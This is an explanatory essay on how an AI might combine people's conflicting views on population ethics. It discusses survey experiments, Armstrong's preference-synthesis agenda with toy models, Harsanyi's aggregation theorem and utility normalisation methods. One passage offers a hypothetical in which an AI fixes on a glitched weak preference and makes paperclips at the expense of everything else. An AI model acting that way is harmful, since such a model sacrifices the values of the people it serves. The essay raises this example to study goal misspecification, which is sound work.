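Averaging people's views requires a ranking from each person, which group means don't provide. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, come closest to providing such rankings. They had 115 British adults each divide a budget between two groups of people in 22 rounds. Money raised a group's health, measured from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 100 (the best), but some groups gained more than others from the same amount. In the last twelve rounds, one group did not exist at first. Participants could create it at a health of 0 and then share the budget, which left less for the existing group.

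Allanson and Robson assume that each participant tries to maximise a score for the whole population. Since everyone in the experiment lives for 80 years, it can be written as:

W = N^β × (E − τ)

Here N is the number of people, and E is the health level that would be just as good, if everybody had it, as the actual unequal distribution. With n_j people at health h_j in group j:

E = [Σ (n_j / N) × h_j^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

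The parameter ε measures aversion to inequality. For two equal groups, one at 40 and one at 60, E is the plain average, 50, when ε is 0. E falls to 48 when ε is 2, and approaches 40, the level of the worse-off group, as ε grows. The parameter β runs from 0, where only the level of health counts, to 1, where that level is multiplied by the number of people. The parameter τ is a critical level. With ε at 0 and β at 1, the formula becomes N × (Q − τ), which is the critical-level view.

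The researchers estimated ε from the ten rounds in which both groups already existed, because β and τ make no difference when the population is fixed. They then estimated β and τ from the twelve decisions about whether to create a group. They allowed for mistakes at both stages by assuming that a participant's division of the budget could vary around the best one, and that the chance of creating a group increased gradually with its score advantage over not creating one.

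They report the parameters for 79 people. The median ε was 31, at which a world split between 40 and 60 is only as good as one where everyone is at about 41. Only one participant put efficiency ahead of equality. On population size, opinions were much more divided:

| | τ = 0 | τ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (average) | 1.3% | 20.3% |
| β between 0 and 1 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| β = 1 (total) | 39.2% | 24.1% |

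The largest group cares about total welfare and has no critical level, but it is well short of a majority. The average view fits about a fifth of the sample, though it has almost no support among philosophers.

When β is 0, τ is subtracted equally from the scores of both options and cancels out, so participants' choices can't reveal it. The 20.3 per cent in the top right cell may therefore have no critical level. That leaves about a third of the sample with a critical level that their choices could reveal, not the 54 per cent in the right-hand column. The health scale also has no neutral point. Its zero is the worst health imaginable, so a participant with τ at 20 may think that a life below 20 is not worth living, which is compatible with the ordinary total view.

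Allanson and Robson also asked participants directly for the minimum health at which they would bring someone into existence. The average answer was 48, while the average τ among those whose estimate was above zero was only 19. Among the 79, people's stated thresholds were hardly related to their estimated ones. A designer who asked people for their critical levels would therefore get an average more than twice as high as a designer who inferred them from people's choices.

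The typical participant divided the budget fairly consistently, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points around the best division. Decisions about existence were less consistent. For 30 of the 115 participants, the model explained these decisions no better than random choice did, and Allanson and Robson left these people out. Even for the rest, they had to estimate β, τ and the amount of noise from only twelve yes-or-no answers. The 79 participants they kept were more likely to favour average welfare than the people left out, some of whom had failed the tutorial questions, so a stricter standard for including people would move the average of views towards favouring average welfare.

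People with different parameters can still agree about what to do. Allanson and Robson used each person's formula to predict how they would vote among four policies. They predicted that 92 per cent would choose a policy that produces three people with health levels of 40, 60 and 50. They predicted no votes for a policy that adds a fourth person at 10, although it has the highest total health, because even participants with β at 1 dislike the inequality. But participants disagree about the repugnant conclusion. For 53 per cent of them, no number of additional people at a health of 1 could make the four-person policy better than the alternatives, while for the other 47 per cent, some number could.

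Most of these participants fit the total view, while the Americans leaned towards the average in concrete cases. Nationality is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Allanson and Robson displayed total, average and minimum health on screen throughout, while Caviola and colleagues left participants to work out the totals themselves. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people rely on the average partly because it is easier to see, and might favour the total when that is easier to see. If so, questionnaire designers can shift the average of participants' views by adding one number to the screen.

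### What the errors do to an average

Some of the contradictions come from the choice of questions. If someone follows the total view in general but the average view in particular cases, the survey's question determines which of the two is counted. Asking both questions doesn't solve this, because the result then depends on how many of each there are. Bruers thinks that Caviola and colleagues reduced framing effects, but that these are still hard to avoid in such surveys. Moral judgements may have this problem more generally. The review *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds some, but not strong, experimental evidence that they are affected by factors that should be irrelevant, such as the order in which people see dilemmas.

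Respondents may also count effects that the question was meant to exclude, such as the benefit of a happy child to its parents or the harm that ten billion people might do to the planet. Caviola and colleagues told participants that the large civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation, and excluded those who didn't accept this. Several participants still worried about crowding in their comments. This objection is fairly weak against the preference for creating happy people, which was strongest in an empty world, where there are no parents or neighbours to benefit. The preference for one billion people over ten billion is more doubtful. If it reflects a fear of crowding, an AI that adopted it would count crowding twice, once as lower welfare in its forecasts and again as a dislike of large populations.

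Some participants also misunderstood the numbers. When two populations had the same total happiness, only 47 per cent of participants recognised this. More than a third said that the total for thousands of people at 60 was 60. In the experiment with the billion people at 50, 159 of the 622 recruits misunderstood the zero point, and 96 of these thought that it meant extreme unhappiness. To someone who reads the scale that way, 50 could mean a neutral life, so preferring the thousand blissful people would be sensible. Caviola and colleagues excluded these recruits, though the pattern was the same when they were included. But a program that learned from the raw answers would treat a misreading of the scale as a critical level.

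Participants who had calculated everything correctly still preferred higher averages, so arithmetic mistakes don't fully explain the preference. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) criticises the experiments for leaving out important parts of human flourishing, and interprets the answers as resistance to a purely arithmetic approach. An average of happiness scores alone would omit that objection, because people can't express it on that scale.

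Finally, the respondents come from two rich, English-speaking countries. Bruers, Treich and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, count the American experiments among the first empirical work on attitudes to population ethics, so there is little to compare them with. The make-up of the sample matters even within one country. In the falling-in-love experiment, women required 78 per cent of people to be happy and men required 72 per cent, which is about 3.6 happy people for each unhappy one for women and 2.6 for men. The gap was smaller and not statistically significant in the next two experiments, but differences between continents may be at least as large as those between American men and women.

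### Whether ordinary views are evidence

How much these errors matter depends on the purpose of asking the public. If one population ethics is correct, people's answers might be evidence of which one it is, just as many rough measurements of a table can show its length. Averaging the answers cancels out errors that point in different directions, but errors that most people share, such as overlooking the size of a population, remain in the average. A larger survey would only estimate that mistaken average more precisely.

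Caviola and colleagues suggest looking for the psychological causes of each intuition and discounting those that come from an unreliable process. The preference for higher averages is an obvious candidate for discounting, since reflection weakens it. But telling people to think hard may itself encourage them to multiply the number of people by their average welfare, which favours the total view. The researchers explicitly say they are not claiming that the total view is more rational.

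Philosophers' intuitions need the same scrutiny. Many philosophers treat neutrality about creating happy people as the intuitive view, but the average participant didn't share it. This weakens any argument for person-affecting views that relies on what everybody thinks, though it doesn't refute the views themselves. It is harder to say whether the public's responses should change philosophers' minds about the average view, because participants' concrete choices conflicted with their stated principles.

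Allanson and Robson give a different reason for asking people, which is that they pay for their health system and live with its decisions, so they should have a say where no answer is objectively best. On this view, a person's answer counts because it is their own, even if philosophers think it is mistaken. This is closer to the purpose of Armstrong's agenda, which tries to learn what people prefer. Misreading the scale still causes an error, because the survey then records an opinion the respondent never held. But 35 per cent rejected creating unhappy people in principle and favoured it in the example. Both answers are their own, so respecting their preferences doesn't determine which one to use.

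## Combining one person's conflicting intuitions

Averaging people's views requires one ranking from each person. Dan doesn't have one, because he prefers A+ to A, B to A+ and A to B. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong combines different people's preferences only after each person has a single utility function. He says the AI would construct this function, a process he calls synthesis, because he doesn't think people already have one.

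### From partial preferences to a utility function

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. In a partial preference, a person uses a mental model of a small part of the world to compare two situations that differ in only one respect. One of Armstrong's examples is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. A couple who imagine a third child at the table, and like the idea, have a partial preference about population even if they have never heard of population ethics.

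Armstrong looks at mental models because behaviour alone is not enough to show what people prefer. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had co-written a proof that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its rationality just by watching it. A chess player who loses may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. Allanson and Robson avoided this problem by assuming that their participants were trying to maximise a score and sometimes made mistakes. Armstrong instead assumes that people prefer whatever they picture as better, and he admits that this assumption is a choice. His approach also requires an AI that understands how people picture things. In *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, his shortest summary of the plan, he calls this understanding a human theory of mind and expects it to be very hard to build, because people use theirs without being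 able to explain how.

Few people have a relevant picture in mind at any given moment, so the AI has to ask people questions or predict their answers. Armstrong allows only short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind, since a long conversation can create a preference the person didn't already have. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply. Most of population ethics concerns such situations. The couple's feelings about a third child would count for much more than their opinion of a world with a trillion people.

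The weight of a partial preference is how strongly the person feels it. Suppose Dan's weights are 1 for A+ over A, 3 for B over A+, and 4 for A over B. A simple rule adds half of each weight to the preferred population's score and subtracts half from the other's. A then scores 1.5, B −0.5 and A+ −1. This ranking matches Dan's two stronger preferences and goes against the weakest. He came out indifferent earlier only because all three preferences counted equally.

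A handful of comparisons isn't enough to give every outcome a number, so Armstrong groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds. For example, a fear of muggers becomes a dislike of violence and theft everywhere. He thought standard machine learning should be able to do this. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objected that he values happy conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't settle that yet, and said the problem belonged to an earlier step, where the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to. Population ethics needs the answer either way, because nobody can calculate N × Q without knowing what counts towards N.

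Extension also produces opinions the person never had. If no comparisons connect two groups of outcomes, *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* shifts the scores so that both groups have the same average. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D equally strongly, and no comparisons connect the two pairs. A and C then get the same score, although the person has never compared them.

The AI then puts the extended preferences on a common scale, which is a disputed step, and adds them up according to their weights. Meta-preferences can change those weights. For example, if someone wants to be more generous, their generous preferences gain weight. Each meta-preference can apply only to the ones below it, so a preference for simplicity can't keep increasing its own weight because it is simple. A person can ask for simple preferences to count extra, but can't require the final function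 to be simple.

The method also removes or qualifies preferences that rest on false beliefs. Someone who prefers one billion people to ten billion only because they imagine the larger population would be crowded would end up with a preference against crowding and no preference about population size.

Armstrong wants the process to end in a utility function because other sets of preferences tend to drift. If a person would trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse, the dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions don't account for the possibility that a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that no single scale measures them all. The critical range is a view that involves this kind of incommensurability. Armstrong answered in the interview that a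 complicated enough utility function can capture almost any preferences. It can't capture the critical range, however.

Developers currently use preferences in a much simpler way. According to IEAI (2026), a research institute on AI ethics in Munich, they train models on rankings and comparisons that people or language models supply. This doesn't require working out what any one person wants overall. Armstrong's procedure is still a sketch by comparison, and he writes in *Full toy model for preference learning* that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

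### Armstrong's worked example

Armstrong illustrated the synthesis with H, a person who has not thought hard about population ethics. H has a vague preference for total utilitarianism (weight 4) and some egalitarian preferences (weight 2). H also remembers many examples of good and bad situations from history, novels and films (weight 5). Armstrong thinks fiction is a legitimate source of values, though not of facts. H also likes simple models (weight 3).

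The AI predicts how H would respond to the mere addition argument, the repugnant conclusion and the very repugnant conclusion. H accepts the argument's logic but finds both conclusions repellent, and most of the examples H can think of count against them.

Armstrong then lets the liking for simple models strengthen whichever view the argument supports. In effect, he splits the 3 points between the total view and egalitarianism in the ratio of their weights, 4 to 2, so the total view gets 2 points. Egalitarianism would get 1, but Armstrong says the argument doesn't work for egalitarians, so neither view gets that point. His reason is presumably that A+ contains an inequality that A did not. Not all egalitarians would agree. *Egalitarian concerns and population change* discusses the view that inequality does not make an outcome worse when it comes only from adding people with good lives, and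 asks whether such inequality, even if bad, could outweigh the extra welfare.

H's examples also have to become a function. Armstrong expects the best fit to be mainly some form of prioritarianism, on which a gain matters more the worse off the person who receives it, plus some small corrections. With T for the total view, E for egalitarianism, P for prioritarianism and s for the corrections, the result is:

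H's score = (4 + 2) × T + 2 × E + 5 × (P + s)

When Armstrong explains his final formula, he gives T an initial weight of 3 instead of 4, which looks like a slip but makes a surprising difference. The table scores the four populations from the opening comparison: ten billion people at 8 (A), a hundred billion at 2 (B), thirty billion at 5 (C) and a trillion at 0.3 (D). The functions are invented. T is total welfare, and P is the average of the square roots of people's welfare levels. Both are scaled from 0 for the worst of the four populations to 1 for the best. E adds 2 points to every population because welfare is perfectly equal within each, and s is zero.

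| Population | T weighs 4 (argument ignored) | T weighs 5 (3 + 2) | T weighs 6 (4 + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| B | 6.08 | 6.63 | 7.17 |
| C | 6.97 | 7.29 | 7.61 |
| D | 6.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 |

A wins narrowly if the AI ignores the mere addition argument, C wins with Armstrong's apparent slip, and D wins with the weights he first stated. The total view's share of the combined weight of T, E and P rises only from 36 to 46 per cent between the first column and the last, but the winning world changes from one with ten billion excellent lives to the kind that H recoils from.

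Armstrong expected that, with comparable weights, the sum would favour worlds that do well on all three counts and rule out those that maximise one and minimise the others. C is the kind of world he expected to win, but D wins in the last column with the lowest possible P. He could fairly reply that a real person has many more than three preferences, and that some of the others would count against D. It is hard to say whether they would be enough to change the result without knowing what they are.

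The form of P matters even more. If P is the sum of the square roots instead of their average, D comes first on both T and P and wins whatever the weights are. D has less than four times A's total welfare but about nineteen times its sum of square roots, so this kind of prioritarianism favours D even more strongly than the total view does. Armstrong doesn't say which form he means. H's examples may not settle it either, because the two forms rank outcomes the same way whenever the same number of people exist in each, as in most stories about fairness or sacrifice.

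### Why weak preferences stay in

Armstrong is very reluctant to discard any of H's preferences completely, and would rather keep a doubtful one with a tiny weight. A philosopher might instead tell H to pick the most defensible of these views and drop the rest. Armstrong argues that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, so keeping an unnecessary one does little harm. Dropping one that mattered could do a great deal of harm, because most of the AI catastrophes people describe involve goals that are too simple. He also sees no clear boundary between good and bad simplification.

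One reader replied with an example of a thousand weak preferences, each supposed to score between 0 and 1. Through some glitch, one of them has a maximum of a million, which the AI can reach by making paperclips. The AI then makes paperclips, and the other 999 preferences hardly matter. So keeping a weak preference does little harm only if its scores stay within the expected range. Armstrong agreed that a plain sum was not good enough, but maintained that throwing preferences away is a bad idea.

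He thought a soft minimum would be better than a sum. A soft minimum depends mostly on the least satisfied preferences, so a huge score on one preference can't make up for a very low score on another. The choice of rule matters as much as the choice of weights, because with H's invented functions, a strict minimum of T, E and P would choose B, which the sum never ranks first, whatever T's weight.

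In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, Armstrong says the ideal is to copy how people actually trade off their preferences instead of deciding on a rule in advance. This assumes that people's trade-offs are stable, but no single weight on suffering fitted the answers that Caviola and colleagues collected. An AI copying such answers would still have to decide which questions to take them from.

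### Which arguments the AI tries

Armstrong says one problem with his example is that the choice of arguments is somewhat arbitrary. People often form principles by testing them against whatever cases come to mind. He had the AI try the mere addition argument and the repugnant conclusions because they stand out to him and to many philosophers. A designer who began with the sadistic conclusion would instead test H on the faults of the average and critical-level views. The result also depends on when in the series of arguments the AI treats H's preferences as final.

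Even with the same arguments, the AI can predict H's reaction in more than one way. Armstrong tested the mere addition argument against the total view and egalitarianism separately. If he had tested it against all of H's preferences together, it would have failed, and the total view would have gained nothing. He kept them separate because he thinks the argument sounds persuasive even to people who should reject it, given everything else they want. He is probably right that it sounds persuasive, but that is an odd reason to give it extra weight. In the table, the decision to test the views separately or together is all that determines whether the choice is A or D.

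The example also fits poorly with the agenda's limit on questioning. The mere addition argument has several steps, and Armstrong limits the AI to short questions so that long chains of reasoning can't change people's minds. He notes that a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would in practice remove the limit. If the AI respects the limit, H's reaction to the argument shouldn't count.

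New facts can change the weights as well. H may care about equality because H imagines what it is like to be very poor, and may be wrong about how much poor people suffer. Correcting this mistake would probably change how strongly H cares about equality, so the AI can't just replace the false belief and leave the preference unchanged.

### Judging each step and judging the whole

People find each step of the mere addition argument persuasive but are revolted by its conclusion. Armstrong built a toy model of this kind of conflict, using smiles instead of populations because many of his readers already had strong opinions about population ethics.

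The model contains 100 people, and its worlds differ only in the number n who are smiling. One preference says that more smiles are always better. The other says that it is creepy when nearly everyone smiles, and treats every smile after the 94th as a loss:

U₁ = 2n − 100

U₂ = 2 × min(94 − n, 0)

After Armstrong scales the two functions, each extra smile raises the first by 0.02, and each smile after the 94th lowers the second by about 4.8. With equal weights, the sum rises slowly until 94 people are smiling and then drops steeply. The AI stops at 94 as long as the second preference's weight is more than about 0.4 per cent of the first's. Below that, it makes everyone smile.

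Armstrong suggests that population ethics could work similarly. The total view would serve as U₁, and the average view, or a dislike of worlds where everyone is very badly off, would serve as U₂. If a hundred rounds of mere addition and levelling lead from A to D, and H approves of every step but dislikes the last six worlds, the AI stops just before those six.

Both intuitions have then affected the result, which doesn't happen under most population axiologies. But the AI stops where H's dislike begins, and H may not know where that is. If it begins after step 40 instead, the AI stops at 40. The dislike also needs about 36 per cent of the other preference's weight to have this effect, because Armstrong's scaling shrinks a dislike that covers more of the worlds.

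The compromise disappears if both preferences are reversed, so that each smile is slightly bad but a world in which nearly everyone smiles is wonderful. Nobody smiles unless the second preference weighs more than about 1.9 times as much as the first, in which case everyone does. Similarly, if someone regards each birth as a small burden but a galaxy full of people as magnificent, the AI would either add nobody or fill the galaxy, depending on the weights.

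### Synthesis or reflection

Philosophers usually handle conflicting intuitions by revising their principles and judgements until the two agree, a state known as reflective equilibrium. An AI could try to predict what H would believe after years of this process, and treat that as H's view.

Armstrong's main objection is that someone who keeps removing conflicts among their preferences may reach equilibrium by losing things they value, since a person with very simple preferences, or none, is already in equilibrium. Consistency also doesn't keep people close to their original values, because they judge each change by the values they hold at the time. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described an imaginary version of himself who wants to become more compassionate. This person comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because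 of the damage they do to mountains. Each stage looks like an improvement from the one before, as in the mere addition argument, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the result.

He doesn't object to a single round of idealisation, and he wants a result that is consistent and not too far from the starting point. That requires a limit on the distance, but he doesn't say how to set one. His synthesis already includes some reflection, because the AI attributes to H a reaction to an argument H may never have heard. It will include more reflection for people who strongly want consistent principles, because it takes their meta-preferences into account.

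People may accept the result of reflection more readily than that of synthesis, because they have reached it themselves. Armstrong expects most people to reject any account of their preferences that an AI gives them, mainly because it comes from an AI. He also concedes that people want to keep learning morally, which a utility function built from today's preferences only partly allows. For example, H might read Parfit next year and change their mind about A+.

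Armstrong also objects to reflective equilibrium because people with very different starting points might all arrive at similar views. He thinks this would mean the process had thrown away most of what made them different. Whether convergence is a problem depends partly on whether some theory of population ethics is correct, because if one is, we should hope for convergence.

Dai thinks people may have true values, and in his exchange with Armstrong he suggested that they might eventually work out what these are. Until then he would keep options open, and would consider Armstrong's procedure only as a second-best, in case time or competition forces a choice. Armstrong said he was entirely convinced that no true values exist. He argued that different assumptions about the same human yield different values, and that people have only their own contradictory meta-preferences to choose between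 the assumptions. Dai asked how he could be sure that people would not get better at choosing, given that philosophy makes progress. Armstrong answered that progress uncovers truths, which may not make anything easier. For example, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, although computing would be simpler if one could.

Much of the clearest progress in population ethics so far consists of impossibility theorems, which supports Armstrong's answer. But the theorems don't imply that all rankings are equally good. Armstrong finds it plausible that some sets of moral axioms are almost objectively better than others, though he doesn't expect there to be a single best set.

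Keeping options open doesn't spare the designer from making choices either. In the discussion under *A theory of human values*, one commenter argues that people must at some point hand control to a framework or a reflection procedure specified in advance. Somebody would then have to decide how long H reflects, what H reads and in what order, which are much the same choices Armstrong had to make. Dai's advice is most useful where the alternatives are hard to reverse. For example, people can decide later to enlarge a small population, but they can't undo the creation of a trillion people.

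## Putting different people's views on a common scale

Suppose the synthesis succeeds and an AI has one utility function for each person. The simplest way to combine k functions is a weighted sum:

U(X) = a₁ × U₁(X) + a₂ × U₂(X) + … + aₖ × Uₖ(X)

Here X is an outcome, such as population A. Uᵢ(X) is the number person i's function assigns to X, and aᵢ is that person's weight. If every weight is 1/k, U is the plain average of everyone's functions. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how U ranks outcomes, so adding people's functions and averaging them lead to the same choices.

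### Harsanyi's argument for adding

An AI could also multiply people's scores, or go by the lowest one, so adding them needs a justification. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the best-known one. His theorem is about lotteries, which give each outcome some probability, such as an even chance of A or B. It has three premises:

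1. Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility. In other words, they have a utility function and prefer the lottery with the higher average score, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability.
2. The combined ranking also goes by expected utility, with some function of its own.
3. If everyone thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, so does the combined ranking. If at least one of them also thinks it is better, the combined ranking puts it higher.

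It follows that the combined function is a weighted sum of the individual functions, possibly plus a constant, and that everyone can have a positive weight.

If each person's expected score is the same for two lotteries, the third premise makes the lotteries equal in the combined ranking, so the combined score can depend only on the individual scores. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected score is halfway between their scores for the two, and by the second premise the combined score must be halfway too. Only a weighted sum of the individual scores, plus a constant, behaves this way for every pair of lotteries.

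In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato distinguishes what each part of the third premise contributes. If the combined ranking only has to rank two lotteries equally whenever everyone does, some weights may be negative, so one person's approval could count against an outcome. If it has to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, negative weights are unnecessary, but the AI can still give some people zero weight. The full premise allows everyone's weight to be positive.

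As Greaves presents Harsanyi's theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the individual rankings describe how good outcomes are for each member of a fixed population. Harsanyi was not trying to solve population ethics, but the mathematics also works if the rankings are people's moral views. The people whose views are included must then stay the same, while the populations they rank can be of any size.

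*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It argues that a designer who wants to add a separate term for equality should distrust that intuition before giving up one of the theorem's premises. This advice is easier to accept for moral views than for welfare, because the function representing a person's moral views already includes any dislike of inequality between people, so a weighted sum will take it into account.

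The premises are still open to doubt. Dan does not satisfy the first, and the second excludes a critical range. The third is questionable when people agree for incompatible reasons. Suppose Ann supports a policy because she expects it to lead to a vast population, and Cara supports it because she expects a small and very happy one. At least one of them is wrong about the facts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the policy is good. An AI can avoid this problem by combining people's utility functions with its own probabilities.

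### What the theorem leaves open

Any positive weights satisfy the premises. Ann's view could count 99 times as much as Cara's, or the other way round. Greaves defends Harsanyi against other criticisms but accepts that his theorem supports only a weighted sum and doesn't show that the weights should be equal. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he expected a lot of fighting over the weights.

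A utility function has no natural unit, so it is also unclear what equal weights would mean. If Ann's scores for A, B and C are 80, 200 and 150, she is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery with a 58 per cent chance of B and a 42 per cent chance of A. Cara's scores are 8, 2 and 5, so she is indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of A or B. Rescaling Cara's scores wouldn't change her choices, so we can't tell from their choices whether Ann prefers B to A more strongly than Cara prefers A to B. Doubling Cara's weight has the same effect as doubling her scores, so choosing weights and choosing scales are the same problem.

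Sometimes the AI's weights can't be worked out from the combined function. Pivato states that the weights are unique, up to a common multiple, if for each person there are two lotteries that only that person distinguishes. Suppose Ann and Ben, whose critical levels are 0 and 2, are joined by someone whose level is 1. This person's function is the average of the other two, so whenever Ann and Ben are both indifferent between two lotteries, the third person is too. Splitting the weight equally between Ann and Ben therefore produces the same ranking as giving it all to the third person.

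Even one person's scores require more information than a population axiology provides. Ann could rank populations by total welfare but dislike risk, so she might prefer C for certain to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of B. Her dislike of risk would change the gaps between her scores but not their order. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark used this kind of difference to object that Harsanyi had not shown that his utilities measure well-being. Greaves thinks their dispute with Harsanyi is mainly about what the word "well-being" means. A program that averages views still has to settle the matter, because the average depends on the gaps.

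### Three ways to choose a scale

Normalisation rescales people's functions so that they can be added. Three common methods use these formulas:

- Min–max: normalised score = (U − min) / (max − min)
- Mean–max: normalised score = (U − mean) / (max − mean)
- Variance: normalised score = (U − mean) / σ

Each person's minimum, maximum and mean come from their own scores for the outcomes being considered. Dividing by the standard deviation σ, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, gives everyone's scores a variance of 1. Min–max sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Mean–max sets their mean score to 0 and their best outcome to 1. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he was using mean–max.

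In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong describes most of these methods in terms of how much of their own utility people would give up to switch from one outcome to another. For min–max, the switch is from the result of the worst possible decisions to the result of the best. The method then treats the most that each person would give up as the same amount for everyone.

Suppose Ann holds the total view and Cara holds the average view. For now, A, B and C are the only possible populations, and each has equal weight in the means and standard deviations. The last three columns show the averages of Ann's and Cara's normalised scores.

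| Population | Ann | Cara | Raw sum | Min–max | Mean–max | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 | 88 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| B | 200 | 2 | 202 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| C | 150 | 5 | 155 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

B, which is Ann's favourite and Cara's least favourite, has the highest raw sum, but C has the highest average under all three normalisations. Under min–max, A and B tie because each scores 1 for one person and 0 for the other. C beats them because it is 58 per cent of the way up Ann's scale and halfway up Cara's. Mean–max puts B ahead of A, while variance puts A very slightly ahead of B.

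### Giving everyone an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that normalizing by variance is the best of these methods. They mostly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they think their arguments also apply to combining different people's utilities. Their guiding principle, equal say, is that views with equal weight should have equal influence over decisions.

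One of their examples compares the total and average views. If we choose a scale on which the two views agree about worlds containing one person, the total view determines almost every practical decision about population, even when the decision-maker thinks the average view is much more likely to be right. If we instead choose a scale on which they agree about worlds of some enormous size, the average view determines almost every decision.

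Mean–max treats some views unequally because it ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. Suppose one person scores nine out of ten outcomes 1 and the other 0, perhaps because it is the only one in which humanity dies out. The mean is 0.9, so mean–max divides the scores by 0.1, and the gap between best and worst becomes 10. Another person scores one outcome 1 and the other nine 0. Their mean is 0.1, so mean–max divides by 0.9, and the gap becomes about 1.1. The two sets of scores are mirror images, but the first person's gap counts nine times as much as the second's.

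Min–max treats those two people equally, but it can let a theory someone thinks very unlikely decide what they should do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Min–max makes one lie as bad, on the second theory, as the difference between the best and worst outcomes on the first. It therefore implies that Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

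A similar problem can arise in population ethics. One person might consider a population unacceptable if anyone in it is in agony, acceptable otherwise, and see no other differences. Suppose 50 of 100 outcomes are acceptable to this person. Another person gives 98 of the 100 a middling score, one a very high score and one a very low score. Min–max scaling makes the gap between best and worst 1 for both people. Scaling by variance makes it 2 for the first person and about 14 for the second, so a change from unacceptable to acceptable for the first person no longer counts as much as a change from worst to best for the second.

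These examples count against the other methods, but they don't show that normalising by variance is right. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore give two mathematical arguments. The first starts from the fact that someone who gives every outcome the same score has no influence on any decision. If we treat a person's scores as coordinates, we can measure how far they are from the nearest point where all the scores are equal. For Cara, every score at that point is 5, and her distance from it is √(3² + 3² + 0²), or about 4.2. Ann's distance is about 85. On this measure, Ann has about twenty times as much say as Cara in the raw sum. The distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so making it equal for everyone leads to variance normalisation.

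This argument depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest single difference between two sets of scores, the same reasoning leads to min–max. If we use the sum of the differences, it leads to a method based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct, but they find it mathematically attractive because it treats all directions alike.

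The second argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose we don't know the views of the rest of the group, and we give one person's view a tiny amount of extra weight. This will occasionally change which outcome the AI chooses, and the person will consider the new outcome better by some amount. Under certain assumptions, normalising by variance is the only method that makes the expected improvement, measured on the normalised scales, equal for everyone. If we count only how often the choice changes, and ignore how much it matters to the person, the argument instead favours equalising the average gap between two outcomes picked at random.

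One assumption is that we don't know which outcomes the rest of the group will favour. But we have some evidence about people's real views on population. For example, the participants studied by Caviola and colleagues thought, on average, that adding a happy person was good. An equal say in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee that Ann and Cara will have equal influence among the people who actually exist.

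Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the objection that we owe fairness to people, not to theories, so if little is at stake according to a theory, the common scale should reflect that. This objection is weaker when the views belong to people. But equalising people's scales for population alone would give someone who hardly cares about the subject as much say as someone who cares about little else. It is better to normalise each person's whole utility function. Someone who mainly wants good health and a quiet street would then use only a small part of their total say on population.

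Variance has its own weakness, because listing an outcome twice can change the ranking. Suppose the AI could bring about B in two ways that differ only in the colour of the ink on a form, which nobody cares about. If it lists both, A's average stays at −0.03 while B's rises from −0.04 to −0.02, so B overtakes A. Min–max is unaffected, because the duplicate changes nobody's best or worst outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight outcomes by probability, so the AI could avoid the problem by splitting B's probability between the two versions, provided it recognises them as duplicates.

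Armstrong, who worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, worries more that splitting one possible situation into two that differ only in an irrelevant detail can change the variance, even when the probabilities are right. He found that min–max, although simplistic, had the best formal properties of the methods they compared.

### Which outcomes set the scale

Suppose D, the trillion people at 0.3, also becomes possible. The average scores are now:

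| Population | Min–max | Mean–max | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.38 | −0.14 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Under all three methods, A and C have changed places in the ranking, although neither Ann nor Cara has changed her mind about them. D is Ann's new best outcome and Cara's new worst. Under min–max, this lowers C from 0.58 to 0.32 on Ann's scale and raises it from 0.50 to 0.61 on Cara's. The fall is larger than the rise, so C drops below A.

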